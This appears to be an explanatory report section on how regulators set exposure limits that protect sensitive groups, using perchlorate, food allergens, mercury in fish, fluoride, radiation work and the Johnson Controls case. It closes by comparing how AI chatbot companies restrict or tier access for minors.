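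Laboratory work on human cells gives broadly similar results. Nour Abdo and colleagues (2015) exposed immune cells grown from more than 1,000 people to 179 chemicals and measured how much of each chemical killed them. Weihsueh Chiu, Fred Wright and Ivan Rusyn (2017) used these results to estimate how far the most sensitive 1% of people lie from the median. For the typical chemical the gap was a factor of 2.5, below the factor of 3.16 that regulators allow for differences in response, but the 90% range ran from 1.4 to 9.6. Real people probably vary more than this, because tests on cells in dishes could not capture differences in how livers and kidneys process a chemical, or the effects of pregnancy, old age or illness.

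California's 2008 guidelines already allow a factor of 10, instead of 3.16, for unmeasured differences in how infants and adults handle a substance. This raises the total factor for differences among people from the usual 10 to about 30. Julia Varshavsky and colleagues (2023) argued that the usual factor also leaves out poverty, stress and exposure to other chemicals, all of which can make people more vulnerable. On the evidence so far, 10 is a reasonable guess for an ordinary chemical, but it can't be relied on for any particular one.

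### Perchlorate in drinking water

Perchlorate, a chemical used in rocket fuel and fireworks, can seep into groundwater. It blocks the thyroid gland from taking up iodine, which the gland needs to make hormones. A fetus depends on its mother's thyroid hormones for brain development, and a pregnant woman who is already short of iodine has little to spare.

In 2005 the NRC recommended a reference dose that started from a study by Monte Greer and colleagues (2002). Healthy adults had drunk perchlorate for two weeks while the researchers measured how much iodine their thyroids took up. The lowest dose was 7 micrograms per kilogram per day, which only seven people received, and it caused no significant change. The NRC considered this a cautious starting point, because a small drop in iodine uptake is harmless in itself and merely comes before any harm. It then applied a factor of 10 to protect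 the fetuses of women with an underactive thyroid or too little iodine:

- 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per day

Massachusetts used the same study but thought 7 micrograms might already have had an effect. It divided that dose by 100 to get a reference dose of 0.07 micrograms, and in 2006 it set a limit of 2 micrograms per litre of drinking water.

EPA adopted a reference dose of 0.7 and in 2008 calculated that 15 micrograms per litre would be safe for a pregnant woman. It later applied the same reference dose to other stages of life, including infancy. Because infants drink much more water for their weight, the level of concern fell to about 4 micrograms per litre. EPA's estimate of how many people might be drinking water above the level of concern rose from 2 million to as many as 16 million. On this basis, EPA decided in 2011 that it should regulate perchlorate.

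The agency's scientific advisers then told it to work from actual harm to children instead of from iodine uptake in adults. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulation for Perchlorate* (2026) does so in two steps. A model of the body first estimates how much a dose of perchlorate lowers thyroid hormone in an iodine-deficient woman in early pregnancy. A study of 3,600 mothers and their children then links the mother's hormone level to the child's IQ. According to the two together, 3.1 micrograms per kilogram per day would lower the average IQ of these women's children by one point. EPA divides this dose by 3 for remaining differences among people, and converts the result into a level in water:

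- 3.1 ÷ 3 ≈ 1 microgram per kilogram per day
- 1 × 0.8 ÷ 0.0354 ≈ 23 micrograms per litre, which EPA rounds to 20

The 0.8 leaves a fifth of the reference dose to cover perchlorate from food. EPA assumes that a woman of childbearing age drinks 0.0354 litres of water per kilogram of body weight each day.

After two decades of work, the reference dose has risen only from 0.7 to 1. But the new model shows how misleading the study of healthy adults would have been without an uncertainty factor. The dose that had no significant effect on them was more than twice the dose that EPA estimates lowers IQ by one point in the most sensitive children. A factor of 10 was enough to cover that difference, though the NRC could not have known that in 2005.

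EPA's choice of how much harm to start from affected the limit more than the new science did. When EPA ran the model for a 2019 proposal, starting from a loss of one IQ point gave a limit of 18 micrograms per litre, two points gave 56, and three gave 90. EPA proposed 56 then and has now gone back to one point. That decision accounts for most of the drop from 56 to 20, and it changes the limit by about as much as the uncertainty factor of 3.

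The figure of 20 is a health goal that water companies do not have to meet. EPA is considering an enforceable limit of 20, 40 or 80. US drinking-water law, unlike the Clean Air Act, lets EPA consider cost when setting that limit. EPA estimates that a limit of 20 would cost $16.1 million a year and bring measurable benefits of $8.3 million a year, at a 3% discount rate, and says that the benefits of every limit it examined would fail to justify the cost. At a limit of 80, a woman drinking the amount of water EPA assumes would take in about 2.8 micrograms of perchlorate per kilogram per day. Perchlorate from food would bring her total to nearly 3.1, the level at which EPA predicts the loss of an IQ point, leaving almost no margin for differences among sensitive women.

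EPA tried to abandon the perchlorate rule in 2020, but a federal appeals court held in 2023 that the agency had to proceed. The Independent's *EPA says it will propose drinking water limit for perchlorate* reports that EPA expects fewer than one in 1,000 water systems to exceed the proposed limits. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group that sued EPA, still considers perchlorate a widespread health threat. EPA's *Perchlorate in Drinking Water* gives 21 May 2027 as the deadline for a final rule.

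### Food allergens

With food allergens, researchers can avoid most of this guesswork by testing sensitive people directly. Someone with a peanut allergy eats gradually larger amounts under medical supervision until a doctor can see a reaction. Hundreds of these tests show how thresholds vary within the sensitive group, so regulators don't need an uncertainty factor to estimate that variation. They still have to decide what share of the group to protect.

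In 2021, a panel of experts convened by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and WHO faced this choice. Food authorities had asked it for thresholds below which "the majority of allergic consumers" would not react. The panel considered dividing a harmless dose by an uncertainty factor, but preferred to fit curves to the test results (FAO/WHO, 2021). It then compared the doses to which 1% and 5% of allergic people would react, and chose the 5% dose.

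The panel's main reason was the severity of the reactions. All the symptoms recorded at doses up to the 5% level were mild or moderate. Separate clinical data suggested that up to 5% of reactions at either dose might count as anaphylaxis, which can affect the whole body, but none of these was severe. Food anaphylaxis kills about one in every 100,000 people with a food allergy each year, and the panel found no reports of a death at or below either dose. It reasoned that a stricter dose was worth choosing only if it would materially improve public health, and it wanted to take into account the unintended consequences of a stricter dose, such as warning labels on more foods that most allergic people can safely eat.

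The panel rounded the 5% doses down and grouped similar foods. Its reference doses are 1 milligram of protein for walnut, cashew and almond, 2 for peanut and egg, 3 for hazelnut, 5 for wheat and fish, and 200 for shrimp. Food Safety News (2023) reported that the experts later settled on 2 milligrams for milk and sesame. Manufacturers have to convert these amounts into concentrations. Two milligrams of peanut protein is 40 milligrams per kilogram of food in a 50-gram snack, but 4 in a 500-gram meal.

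The argument about severity is persuasive but has one weakness. If up to 5% of reactions are anaphylactic at both doses, the higher dose still causes up to five times as many anaphylactic reactions, because five times as many people react. If a million allergic people each ate the same dose, up to 2,500 might have anaphylaxis at the 5% dose and up to 500 at the 1% dose. Whether this difference matters depends on how frightening and dangerous a non-severe episode is. The full FAO/WHO report acknowledges the underlying question of how much risk is tolerable to the people affected. Supervised tests may also miss some of the most sensitive people, since doctors can be reluctant to test a patient who has nearly died from a reaction.

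Britain has so far been stricter. The Committee on Toxicity, which advises the UK's Food Standards Agency, notes that the agency and parts of the food industry use the 1% dose, and that moving to the 5% dose could be a significant change. For peanut, the 1% dose is 0.2 milligrams of protein and the 5% dose is 2.1 milligrams, according to the published curves.

A standard factor of 10 would also be far too small here. If a single lognormal curve ran through those two figures, its GSD would be about 30, and a limit set at one-tenth of the median allergic person's threshold would leave roughly a quarter of allergic people unprotected. This is only a rough illustration, because the researchers averaged several types of curve, but a factor of 10 would be inadequate on any plausible curve through those points.

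### The charge that stacked factors overprotect

Critics of reference doses usually complain that they are too cautious. Each factor errs on the side of caution, and multiplying several together can produce an extremely cautious result. In its assessment of GenX, EPA started from a dose in mice equivalent to 0.01 milligrams per kilogram per day in humans. It divided by 10 for differences among people, 3 for differences between species, 10 for the short length of the study and 10 for gaps in the research. Dividing by the combined factor of 3,000 gave a reference dose of 0.000003 milligrams per kilogram per day.

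Suppose an assessor needs four factors of 10, each large enough in 95% of cases. Multiplying them gives a total factor of 10,000. But if the errors are unrelated and equally likely to go in either direction, they partly cancel out, and a total factor of 100 would be large enough in 95% of cases.

The calculation makes the critics' case look stronger than it is, though. Errors in extrapolating from animals to people don't cancel out, because a rat usually tolerates a higher dose per kilogram than a person does. Differences among people are real variation, not errors. Better research could show that a chemical is less dangerous than feared, but a limit based on the average person still wouldn't protect the most sensitive 1% of the population. It makes more sense to reduce the factors that cover missing knowledge than the one that covers human variation.

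According to EPA, some of its scientists took the absence of widespread illness among exposed people as a sign that the traditional factors were large enough, while others disagreed. The sceptics have the better case when the harm is subtle, because nobody would notice, for example, an average loss of one IQ point without looking for it.

Stacking factors also makes chemicals harder to compare. Chiu notes in slides for the Society for Risk Analysis (2020) that assessments with more factors are more cautious, by an unknown amount, and that a reference dose does not specify what share of the population it protects. A poorly studied chemical may therefore have a much lower reference dose than a well-studied one that is equally dangerous. This gives manufacturers a useful incentive to fill gaps in the data. It also makes reference doses poorly suited to weighing costs, because regulators cannot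 use them to work out how many more people would be harmed if the limit were doubled.

### Substances with no known safe dose

EPA doesn't use a reference dose for most cancer risks, because setting one means assuming that some dose is harmless. Instead, it estimates how steeply the risk rises with the dose, and regulators choose a level of risk to allow, often between one extra case of cancer in 10,000 people and one in a million over a lifetime.

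The NRC argued in 2009 that many other effects may have no harmless dose either. Each person may have a threshold, but some people are already at theirs because of illness or other exposures. Perchlorate is a plausible example. Nitrate, which is common in vegetables and well water, also blocks iodine uptake, so a woman with little iodine and plenty of nitrate may have no spare capacity left to offset the effect of any perchlorate she drinks. A large population will include some women like her, so no uncertainty factor can give a dose that is harmless to everyone.

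The lognormal formula implies the same thing, since the share of people left unprotected shrinks as F grows but never reaches zero. EPA never set a reference dose for lead, and its health goal for lead in drinking water is zero. Many towns can't meet that goal because of their pipes, so the enforceable rules require water companies to treat the water and replace the pipes.

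## Counting what a strict limit takes from everyone else

A reference dose describes only harm, so it doesn't show what people lose by staying below it. This hardly matters for lead or perchlorate, because people gain nothing from swallowing them. Other exposures have benefits too. Fish contains mercury, but it supplies nutrients that a fetus needs. Fluoride in tap water protects teeth, but it may affect the developing brain at some dose. In these cases, whoever sets the limit also needs to compare the harm a strict limit prevents with the benefits it removes.

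### What to count

The tally has four entries:

- how many people the limit restricts without need
- how much each of them loses
- what they turn to instead
- how much harm the sensitive group avoids

In the invented population of 1,000, the strict limit took 90 points from each typical person, or 85,500 in total. A harmless substitute that gave each of them 80 of those points would reduce the total loss to 9,500, while a substitute with risks of its own could raise it above 85,500.

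The example also assumed that sensitive people gave up nothing they could have had safely. That is often wrong when the exposure also has benefits. For example, a fetus gets both mercury and nutrients from the fish its mother eats. The last entry therefore has to be a net figure, and a strict enough limit can leave even the sensitive group worse off.

Reducing a person's exposure to lead never leaves that person worse off. But a person who eats no fish may do worse than one who eats some, and eating more fish does harm only beyond a certain amount of mercury. A regulator who looks only at the range where more fish does harm will set the limit too low.

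### Mercury in fish

Bacteria in water turn mercury into methylmercury, which builds up along the food chain, so large predators such as swordfish contain the most. EPA's reference dose for methylmercury, 0.1 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day, protects the fetus, whose brain is more sensitive than an adult's. According to the Global Seafood Alliance's *Public health implications of reported dietary changes remain unclear*, an industry article, the dose rests mainly on a study in the Faroe Islands and includes a tenfold safety factor. In that study, children whose umbilical cord blood contained more mercury did worse on tests of language, attention and memory at age seven. Much of the mercury came from pilot whale meat. A similar study in the Seychelles, where women ate a lot of ocean fish and no whale, found no consistent harm.

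The reference dose allows a 60-kilogram woman 42 micrograms a week. At the average levels FDA has measured, a 113-gram serving of swordfish contains about 112 micrograms of mercury, nearly three weeks' allowance. The same serving of canned albacore tuna contains about 40 micrograms, and salmon about 2.5. She could eat salmon twice a day and stay within the dose, so a limit on fish in general would be a crude way to limit mercury.

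In January 2001 the US government advised pregnant women to avoid shark, swordfish, king mackerel and tilefish, and said they could eat up to 12 ounces (340 grams) a week of other fish. *Decline in fish consumption among pregnant women after a national mercury advisory* (Oken and colleagues, 2003) compared trends in fish consumption before and after the announcement among 2,235 women at obstetric offices in eastern Massachusetts. After the announcement, the women ate about 1.4 fewer servings of fish a month. Aquafeed's *Harvard Study Refutes Mercury 'Survey'* reports that the share eating more than three servings a week fell from 15% to 11%.

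The women ate less canned tuna and white fish, neither of which was on the list of four to avoid. Eating less was sensible for a woman who had been eating tuna every day, but it was over-restriction for one who gave up a weekly piece of cod. The study has no comparison group, so other news about fish may explain some of the fall, and women at one medical practice may not be typical. But supermarket records from nearly 15,000 American households show a similar pattern. After the advice, the fish bought by households with someone at risk contained less mercury in total, but also less omega-3, the group of fatty acids thought to account for much of the benefit of fish. Even households that had bought little omega-3 before the advice bought less of it afterward.

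The value of the advice therefore depends on how people respond to it. *A Quantitative Risk-Benefit Analysis of Changes in Population Fish Consumption* (Cohen, Bellinger and colleagues, 2005) modelled several responses and added up the effects on babies' cognitive development, deaths from heart disease, and strokes.

| Who changes their diet | Result |
|---|---|
| Women of childbearing age switch to fish with less mercury and eat as much as before | Substantial gain for babies, with few losses |
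| Women of childbearing age eat less fish | Much smaller gain, because babies and mothers lose nutrients |
| Other adults eat less fish as well | Net loss, mainly from heart disease and stroke |

Nobody had told other adults to eat less fish, so the loss in the last row comes entirely from misunderstanding. That loss can outweigh the gain to babies because the United States then had about four million births a year and more than 200 million adults. A tiny rise in each adult's risk of a fatal heart attack therefore adds up to many deaths.

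That last result is also the least reliable, because it relies on studies that compared people who chose to eat fish with people who did not, and the fish eaters may have been healthier for other reasons. Large trials of omega-3 capsules have since found little or no effect on deaths from heart disease. Fish may still help in ways that capsules don't, particularly if it replaces processed meat, but the loss to other adults is probably smaller than the model assumed. A food processors' research foundation and a fisheries fund paid for the work, although Cohen and colleagues state that the sponsor had no part in designing or conducting it. The ranking of the first two responses doesn't depend on heart disease and is much more reliable.

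FDA later did its own tally in a draft published in 2009. It described the approach as new for the agency, which normally estimated only the risk from a hazard in food. FDA concluded that the fish women were already eating benefited, on balance, the brain development of about 99% of babies. The effect was neutral for about 1% and harmful for about one in 1,000, apparently because their mothers ate fish relatively high in mercury. In the final version, in 2014, FDA estimated the average benefit at about 0.7 of an IQ point.

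The Environmental Working Group objected to the draft in *FDA's Midnight Mischief Heightens Mercury Risk to Pregnant Women, Infants*, arguing that FDA should steer women towards low-mercury fish and other safe sources of omega-3, such as wild salmon, shrimp and walnuts. This is a good objection to using the tally to advise women on which fish to eat. FDA had compared the fish women eat with no fish at all, and eating fish was easily better. But a woman who gives up swordfish can eat salmon instead, and swordfish has no obvious advantage over salmon for her baby. FDA acknowledged that its figures could not support advice about particular fish, because it had not distinguished between species in estimating the benefits.

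Official advice took years to reflect the evidence. According to NIEHS, the US institute for environmental health research, the government told pregnant women in 2004 to eat at most two servings of fish a week, while maternal health organisations were telling them to eat at least two. Emily Oken, who led the Massachusetts study, said this left women confused. The advice FDA and EPA issued in 2021 sets both a minimum and a maximum. It recommends 8 to 12 ounces a week during pregnancy from a long list of low-mercury fish, including salmon, cod, shrimp and canned light tuna, and names seven kinds to avoid.

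Recent expert reviews support that change. A 2023 FAO/WHO consultation found strong evidence that eating fish benefits people at every stage of life, including pregnancy. A National Academies committee reported in 2024 that most American women and children eat less seafood than the guidelines recommend. Both reviews place more emphasis on the risk of eating too little fish than the 2001 advice did.

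People also seem able to make the switch that Cohen and colleagues considered best. Maron reports in *The Mercury's Falling...in Women's Seafood Consumption* that blood mercury in American women of childbearing age fell by 34% between 1999 and 2010, and the share with worrying levels fell by 65%, although Americans ate about as much fish as before. Mercury can therefore fall without people giving up fish, though the figures don't prove that government advice caused the change.

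### Fluoride in drinking water

A woman can't choose the fluoride content of her tap water as easily as she can choose salmon over swordfish. In 2022, about 209 million Americans drank fluoridated water. The government recommends 0.7 milligrams per litre to protect teeth, and EPA's *Fluoride in Drinking Water* gives the legal maximum as 4.0. Some groundwater naturally contains more than 0.7.

The benefit of water fluoridation is smaller than it used to be, mostly because nearly everyone now brushes with fluoride toothpaste. A 2024 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that in studies since 1975, fluoridation prevented decay in about one baby tooth for every four children. Cochrane had low confidence in this figure, and the data were also consistent with no benefit. Studies from before 1975 found much larger effects.

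Calgary stopped fluoridating its water in 2011, while Edmonton, also in Alberta, continued. Seven or eight years later, about 65% of Calgary's seven-year-olds had decay in their baby teeth, against 55% in Edmonton. The two cities may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that toothpaste and dentists had not fully replaced the fluoride in the water. Calgary resumed fluoridation in 2025. Sung Eun Choi and Lisa Simon (2025) estimated that ending fluoridation across the United States would cause 25.4 million more decayed teeth in children over five years and cost about $9.8 billion. Children whose parents can't afford a dentist would probably suffer most, so a strict limit can harm vulnerable people too.

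The main concern is for fetuses and for infants fed formula made with tap water. A 5-kilogram baby who drinks 0.75 litres of such formula a day takes in about 0.1 milligrams of fluoride per kilogram of body weight, compared with about 0.02 for a 70-kilogram adult who drinks 2 litres of the same water. Breast milk contains almost no fluoride, so a breastfed baby in the same house gets very little.

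Researchers agree more about the effects of high fluoride levels than about those of 0.7 milligrams per litre. The US National Toxicology Program concluded in 2024, with moderate confidence, that children exposed to more than 1.5 milligrams per litre tend to have lower IQs. It did not have enough evidence to judge whether 0.7 affects IQ. Kyla Taylor and colleagues (2025) combined 74 studies, none of them American and most of them at high risk of bias. They found no link with IQ below 1.5 milligrams per litre in studies that measured fluoride in drinking water, but the link persisted at lower levels in studies that measured it in urine.

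Studies closer to American conditions conflict. Rivka Green and colleagues (2019) found that each additional milligram of fluoride per litre of Canadian mothers' urine was associated with an IQ about 4.5 points lower in sons, but not in daughters. Nobody had predicted a difference between the sexes, which makes chance a more plausible explanation. John Robert Warren and colleagues (2025) found that American teenagers who had grown up with fluoridated water did slightly better on school tests than those who had not. They inferred exposure from where people lived, so they could not separate out those who had drunk formula as babies. The evidence of harm at 0.7 milligrams per litre of water is weak, but these studies can't rule out a loss of a point or so in the most exposed children.

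In September 2024 Edward Chen, a federal judge in California, nevertheless ruled against EPA. Campaigners had petitioned the agency to ban water fluoridation under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and sued when it refused. Chen found that fluoridation at 0.7 poses an unreasonable risk of reduced IQ in children. National Law Review's *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case* quotes his caveat that the ruling did not find with certainty that fluoridated water causes harm. He decided that the margin between the doses linked to harm and the doses people receive was too small. The sensitive group included about two million pregnant women and 300,000 babies fed only on formula.

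Chen relied on an estimate that a child loses one IQ point for every 0.28 milligrams of fluoride per litre of the mother's urine, according to Legal Newsline's *SF fed judge overstepped in ordering EPA to review fluoride water limits*. He put the median for pregnant American women at 0.8 and gave 1.89 for the more heavily exposed:

- 0.8 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 2.9 IQ points
- 1.89 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 6.8 IQ points

*ADA calls for EPA to appeal on fluoride*, in the American Dental Association's ADA News, quotes him as seeing ample support for a risk of losing more than four points. These figures probably overstate the effect of tap water. The 0.28 is the cautious end of a statistical range, so the best estimate of the loss is lower. Urine also contains fluoride from food, tea and toothpaste. *Protocol for Developing the Fluoride Human Health Toxicity Assessment* (Dishaw, Austin and colleagues, 2026), EPA's plan for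 its own review, attributes 40% to 70% of Americans' fluoride exposure to drinking water. If the same share applies to pregnant women, water accounts for 1.1 to 2.0 of the 2.9 points.

In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit's *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) vacated the ruling because Chen had "commandeered" the case. He had delayed judgment for the National Toxicology Program's report and held a second trial, although both sides eventually wanted a decision on the evidence from the first. He must now rule on that evidence alone. He must also reconsider whether the campaigners have the right to sue, because the plaintiff they rely on lives where the water is naturally high in fluoride, as National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* explains. The appeals court did not decide whether 0.7 is safe.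 The campaigners have until 18 October 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, according to the Court's docket for *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025, and National Law Review counted ten more states with bills pending in May 2026. Legislatures in Maine, New Hampshire, Montana and North Dakota rejected bans.

EPA's review is also unfinished. The protocol, published in August 2026, explains how the agency will derive a new reference dose from studies of children's teeth and brains, since too much fluoride can also damage enamel. A draft will follow for public comment. Dishaw and colleagues state that the assessment will not consider benefits such as fewer cavities. That is normal for a reference dose and reasonable as a first step. But they add that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could use the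 result in its advice on fluoridation, and in that case someone will have to account for the benefits.

Choi and Simon's estimate has the opposite gap, because it counts effects on teeth but not on IQ. A rough calculation puts the two on one scale. Their $9.8 billion comes to about $2 billion a year. Suppose that an IQ point is worth $20,000 in lifetime earnings, which is close to the values EPA has used, and that about 2.3 million babies a year are born to women on fluoridated water.

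- $2 billion ÷ $20,000 = 100,000 IQ points a year
- 100,000 ÷ 2.3 million ≈ 0.04 of an IQ point per child

On these assumptions, the benefits of ending fluoridation would outweigh the harms if it saved each child more than about 0.04 of an IQ point. Counting toothache and missed school would raise this figure, but even ten times as much would be less than half a point. Detecting an average loss of 0.04 would take about two million children in each comparison group, more than any realistic study could include. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks a small effect on the brain is. The same applies to good effects, so if the small advantage that Warren and colleagues found is real, it would outweigh all the dental benefits.

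### Adding up gains and losses across groups

Critics say such tallies undercount harm to small groups. Common losses are easy to add up, because dentists bill for fillings and shops record what people buy. Rare harm often leaves no record, and an analyst who has no number for it may count it as zero. For example, EPA's comparison of costs and benefits for perchlorate includes only the benefits the agency could measure, so the true benefits may be larger.

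The opposite mistake is also possible, because a small group can get more attention than a large number of people who never learn what they lost. The parents of a child with a diagnosed injury can testify in court. When a man dies of a heart attack, nobody knows whether eating more fish would have saved him, and no campaign forms around him.

An average gain of 0.7 IQ points can be accurate and still hide the children who are harmed. FDA's figure of one harmed baby in 1,000 amounts to about 4,000 a year among four million births. If each lost 5 IQ points, the total loss would be 20,000 points, against a total gain of about 2.8 million for all babies. An analyst would have to give the harmed children's losses about 140 times the usual weight to reverse the result. Reporting those losses separately shows that the children's mothers need advice about which fish to eat, which would help them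 without limiting how much fish anyone else eats.

Some philosophers object to adding up losses across people. T. M. Scanlon (1998) imagines a technician who is suffering painful shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should rescue him immediately, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. On this view, a strict limit can be right even if the total loss exceeds the total gain.

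Alastair Norcross (1997) replies that people often accept trades of this kind. A much lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people think it reasonable to keep the higher one for convenience. A defender of Scanlon can answer that drivers share both the risk and the benefit, whereas the technician gets nothing from the match. That answer works better for a child near a lead smelter than for fluoride or fish, because everyone was once a fetus, and most people who lose a little from early exposure can later benefit from fluoride for their teeth or fish for their hearts.

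A compromise is to add up losses only if they are serious enough to compare with the worst one at stake. Alex Voorhoeve (2014) defends a version that would ignore the disappointment of millions who miss a swordfish steak but count additional deaths from heart disease. Tooth decay is harder to place. A filling seems trivial beside a lasting loss of intelligence, but a young child who needs several teeth removed under general anaesthetic has a serious complaint. Small risks are also hard to place. A one-in-a-million rise in each adult's risk of death looks negligible, yet across 200 million adults it means 200 deaths. Whether those deaths count depends on whether the rule is applied to each person's risk beforehand or to the deaths that result.

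Economists usually convert gains and losses to a common unit so they can add them up. Cohen and colleagues used quality-adjusted life years, which combine length of life with health. Rheinberger, who models similar changes in American fish eating, puts money values on deaths, illness and lost productivity. The choice of unit can favour one group. For example, if analysts value harm by lost earnings, an injury to someone with poor job prospects counts for less.

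Analysts can correct for this by giving some people's gains and losses more weight. Since 2022, NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, has multiplied the health gains from some treatments for severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. Under the UK Treasury's guidance, analysts can give more weight to gains and losses for people with low incomes. US guidance briefly encouraged income weights too, but in 2025 the Trump administration restored the 2003 version, under which agencies should describe effects on different groups separately. NICE's weights are far below the 140 in the fish example, so weights of that size would rarely make a small group's interests outweigh a large total for everyone else.

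No analyst can prove that a particular weight is correct, so it helps to show the groups separately before combining them. The analyst can then calculate the weight at which the decision would change, as with the 19 losses in the invented population. Readers who disagree about how much a sensitive person's injury should count can see whether their disagreement affects the choice of limit.

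## Deciding between one limit for all and separate limits by group

Giving each group its own limit is an obvious option when one group suffers most of the harm and another bears most of the burden of a shared limit, but it works only under certain conditions. American advice on fish takes roughly this approach, steering pregnant women and children away from swordfish and leaving other adults free to eat it.

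### When separate limits work

Separate limits need four things:

- Someone can identify the vulnerable people, or they can identify themselves.
- A rule can reduce their exposure without reducing everyone else's.
- Belonging to the group closely tracks being vulnerable.
- Identifying people does no great harm in itself.

Neighbours share outdoor air, so a regulator cannot set a separate limit for sensitive children, even if it knows exactly which children they are. It can only give them separate advice. The US Air Quality Index, for example, has a category called "unhealthy for sensitive groups", for days when people with asthma should cut back on outdoor exercise and most others can carry on. Such advice leaves sensitive people to protect themselves, and it does little for a child who lives beside a smelter.

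Software largely avoids this problem. A chatbot writes each answer for one account, so a company can refuse a fourteen-year-old's request and grant the same request from her mother. The separation isn't perfect, because families share accounts and teenagers can move to another company's product. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky also ask how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age. Their organization, the child-safety group Common Sense Media, supports separate products for minors in principle but had not yet tested ChatGPT for Teens.

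The other conditions are harder for software to meet. A birth date is easy to define but is a weak indicator of depression or debt. A company could ask about those directly, but most people would be less willing to share a psychiatric history than a driving licence. Age is attractive partly because it is one of the least intrusive facts relevant to vulnerability.

### Declared pregnancy in radiation work

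US rules allow an adult who works with radiation a dose of up to 5 rem a year. The rem is a unit of dose that takes account of biological harm. A fetus is more sensitive, so the federal rule *Dose equivalent to an embryo/fetus* (eCFR, 1991) limits its dose from the mother's work to 0.5 rem over the whole pregnancy. The limits for workers under 18 are 10% of the adult limits, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010).

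An employer can check a worker's age, but the pregnancy limit applies only if the woman declares her pregnancy. Under a note in Oregon's version of the rule, Oregon Administrative Rules' *Radiation Dose Limits*, the declaration must be written and voluntary, but she needs no medical proof. Until she declares, her employer must treat her like any other radiation worker. She can withdraw the declaration later.

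This leaves a gap at the start of pregnancy. For penetrating radiation from outside the body, the fetus receives about the same dose as its mother. If she were working at the adult limit, with the dose spread evenly over the year:

- 5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.42 rem per month
- 0.5 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 1.2 months

The fetus would reach its limit for the whole pregnancy in about five weeks, perhaps before the woman knew she was pregnant. If the fetus's dose is already above 0.5 rem when she declares her pregnancy, or within 0.05 rem of it, the rule lets the employer comply by keeping the additional dose to no more than 0.05 rem for the rest of the pregnancy. The total can therefore lawfully exceed the limit. Most radiation workers receive far less than 5 rem a year, so the gap is much less dangerous than it would be at that dose.

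A woman may also choose not to declare, perhaps because she fears losing hours or a promotion, and the fetus then has no special protection. An employer could provide that protection only by questioning or testing its female staff. The rule leaves the decision with the woman, at some risk to the fetus, and avoids cutting everyone else's dose limit tenfold.

### Johnson Controls and the exclusion of women

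Johnson Controls, a battery maker, at first left the decision to women too. From 1977 it warned them about lead and made those who wanted lead-exposed jobs sign a statement about the risk. It wrote that it appeared to be illegal discrimination to treat every woman who could become pregnant as if she would. But between 1979 and 1983, eight employees became pregnant while their blood lead was above 30 micrograms per decilitre. In 1982 the company barred all women from jobs with high lead exposure unless they had medical proof that they could not have children.

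The ban also covered jobs from which a woman might later transfer into lead work. The American Prospect (1990) reported that the ban applied to women up to age seventy, whether or not they wanted children. At a plant in Fullerton, California, it closed every production job to these women, although only 35% of the jobs were unsafe in pregnancy by the company's own standards. One of the workers who sued, Mary Craig, had chosen to be sterilised to keep her job. Another, Donald Penney, had asked for leave to lower his lead level before becoming a father, and the company had refused.

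Johnson Controls extended the ban beyond pregnant women because it feared that lead would reach the fetus before a woman knew she was pregnant, according to *Clearance of EEOC Policy Guidance on the Supreme Court Decision* (Shapiro, 1991), a Labor Department memo. The radiation rule has the same gap, which Johnson Controls closed by excluding every fertile woman from the work.

All nine justices voted against the company in *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls, Inc* (Blackmun, 1991). US law lets an employer discriminate by sex only where sex is a genuine qualification for the job. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for five justices, held that such a qualification must concern a person's ability to do the work, and fertile women made batteries as efficiently as anyone else. The company's good intentions made no difference, and the extra cost of employing women could not justify the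 ban.

The excluded group was also a poor match for the risk. Blackmun cited national figures showing that about 9% of fertile women become pregnant in a year, so the ban would have excluded roughly ten women for each one who became pregnant. The ban did not cover men, despite evidence that lead also damages their reproductive systems. Nobody had shown that any of the eight babies had birth defects.

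Frank Easterbrook, a judge who had sided with the women in the lower court, wrote that concerns about a "tiny minority" could not set the standard for all. The Clean Air Act does base its limits for everyone on a small minority, but it places the burden on polluters, whereas Johnson Controls placed it on the women it said it was protecting. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration wrote its lead standard in 1978, it found no basis for excluding women of childbearing age and required protective measures in the workplace instead.

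Blackmun left decisions about future children to their parents, and he thought an employer who gave full warnings and was not negligent would probably face no liability. Justice Byron White agreed that the company should lose this case but thought some exclusions could be lawful. He pointed out that a mother who accepts a warning does not sign away her injured child's right to sue. That is a serious objection to relying on consent, because the risk may also harm someone who did not accept it.

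The case concerns sex discrimination at work and does not stop a software company from excluding teenagers. But *A Reallocation of Rights in Industries with Reproductive Health Hazards* identifies implications for other situations where people differ in their vulnerability to toxic substances, and part of the reasoning also applies to AI products. An exclusion can cover far more people than are at risk and can relieve a company of the need to make its product safer.

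### Exclusion, tiers or strict rules for everyone

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, chose to exclude minors from its consumer app. People confirm that they are at least 18 when they sign up, and the company closes accounts it finds belong to minors. Since 2024 it has allowed other businesses to build products for minors on its models, provided they add safeguards. So a teenager can use the same model through another company's homework app but not through Anthropic's own app.

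Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, first tried a separate tier for users under 18, introducing a more cautious model for them in December 2024. Less than a year later it announced that it would end their open-ended chats, and it did so by late November 2025, though they could still use the characters to make videos and stories. In January 2026 it settled several lawsuits from families who said its chatbots had harmed their children.

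OpenAI and Google chose separate limits by age group. J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, reports that Google was testing software in the US that estimates whether someone is under 18 from signals such as search history and YouTube viewing, and that Google applies stricter protections to likely minors. Meta lets teenagers use its general assistant under stricter rules, but in January 2026 it announced that it would pause their access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

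Strict rules for all users are common on particular subjects. For example, no major chatbot is supposed to tell anyone how to build a bomb. Strict rules across a whole product are rarer, and in 2025 OpenAI presented its general caution as something it wanted to relax.

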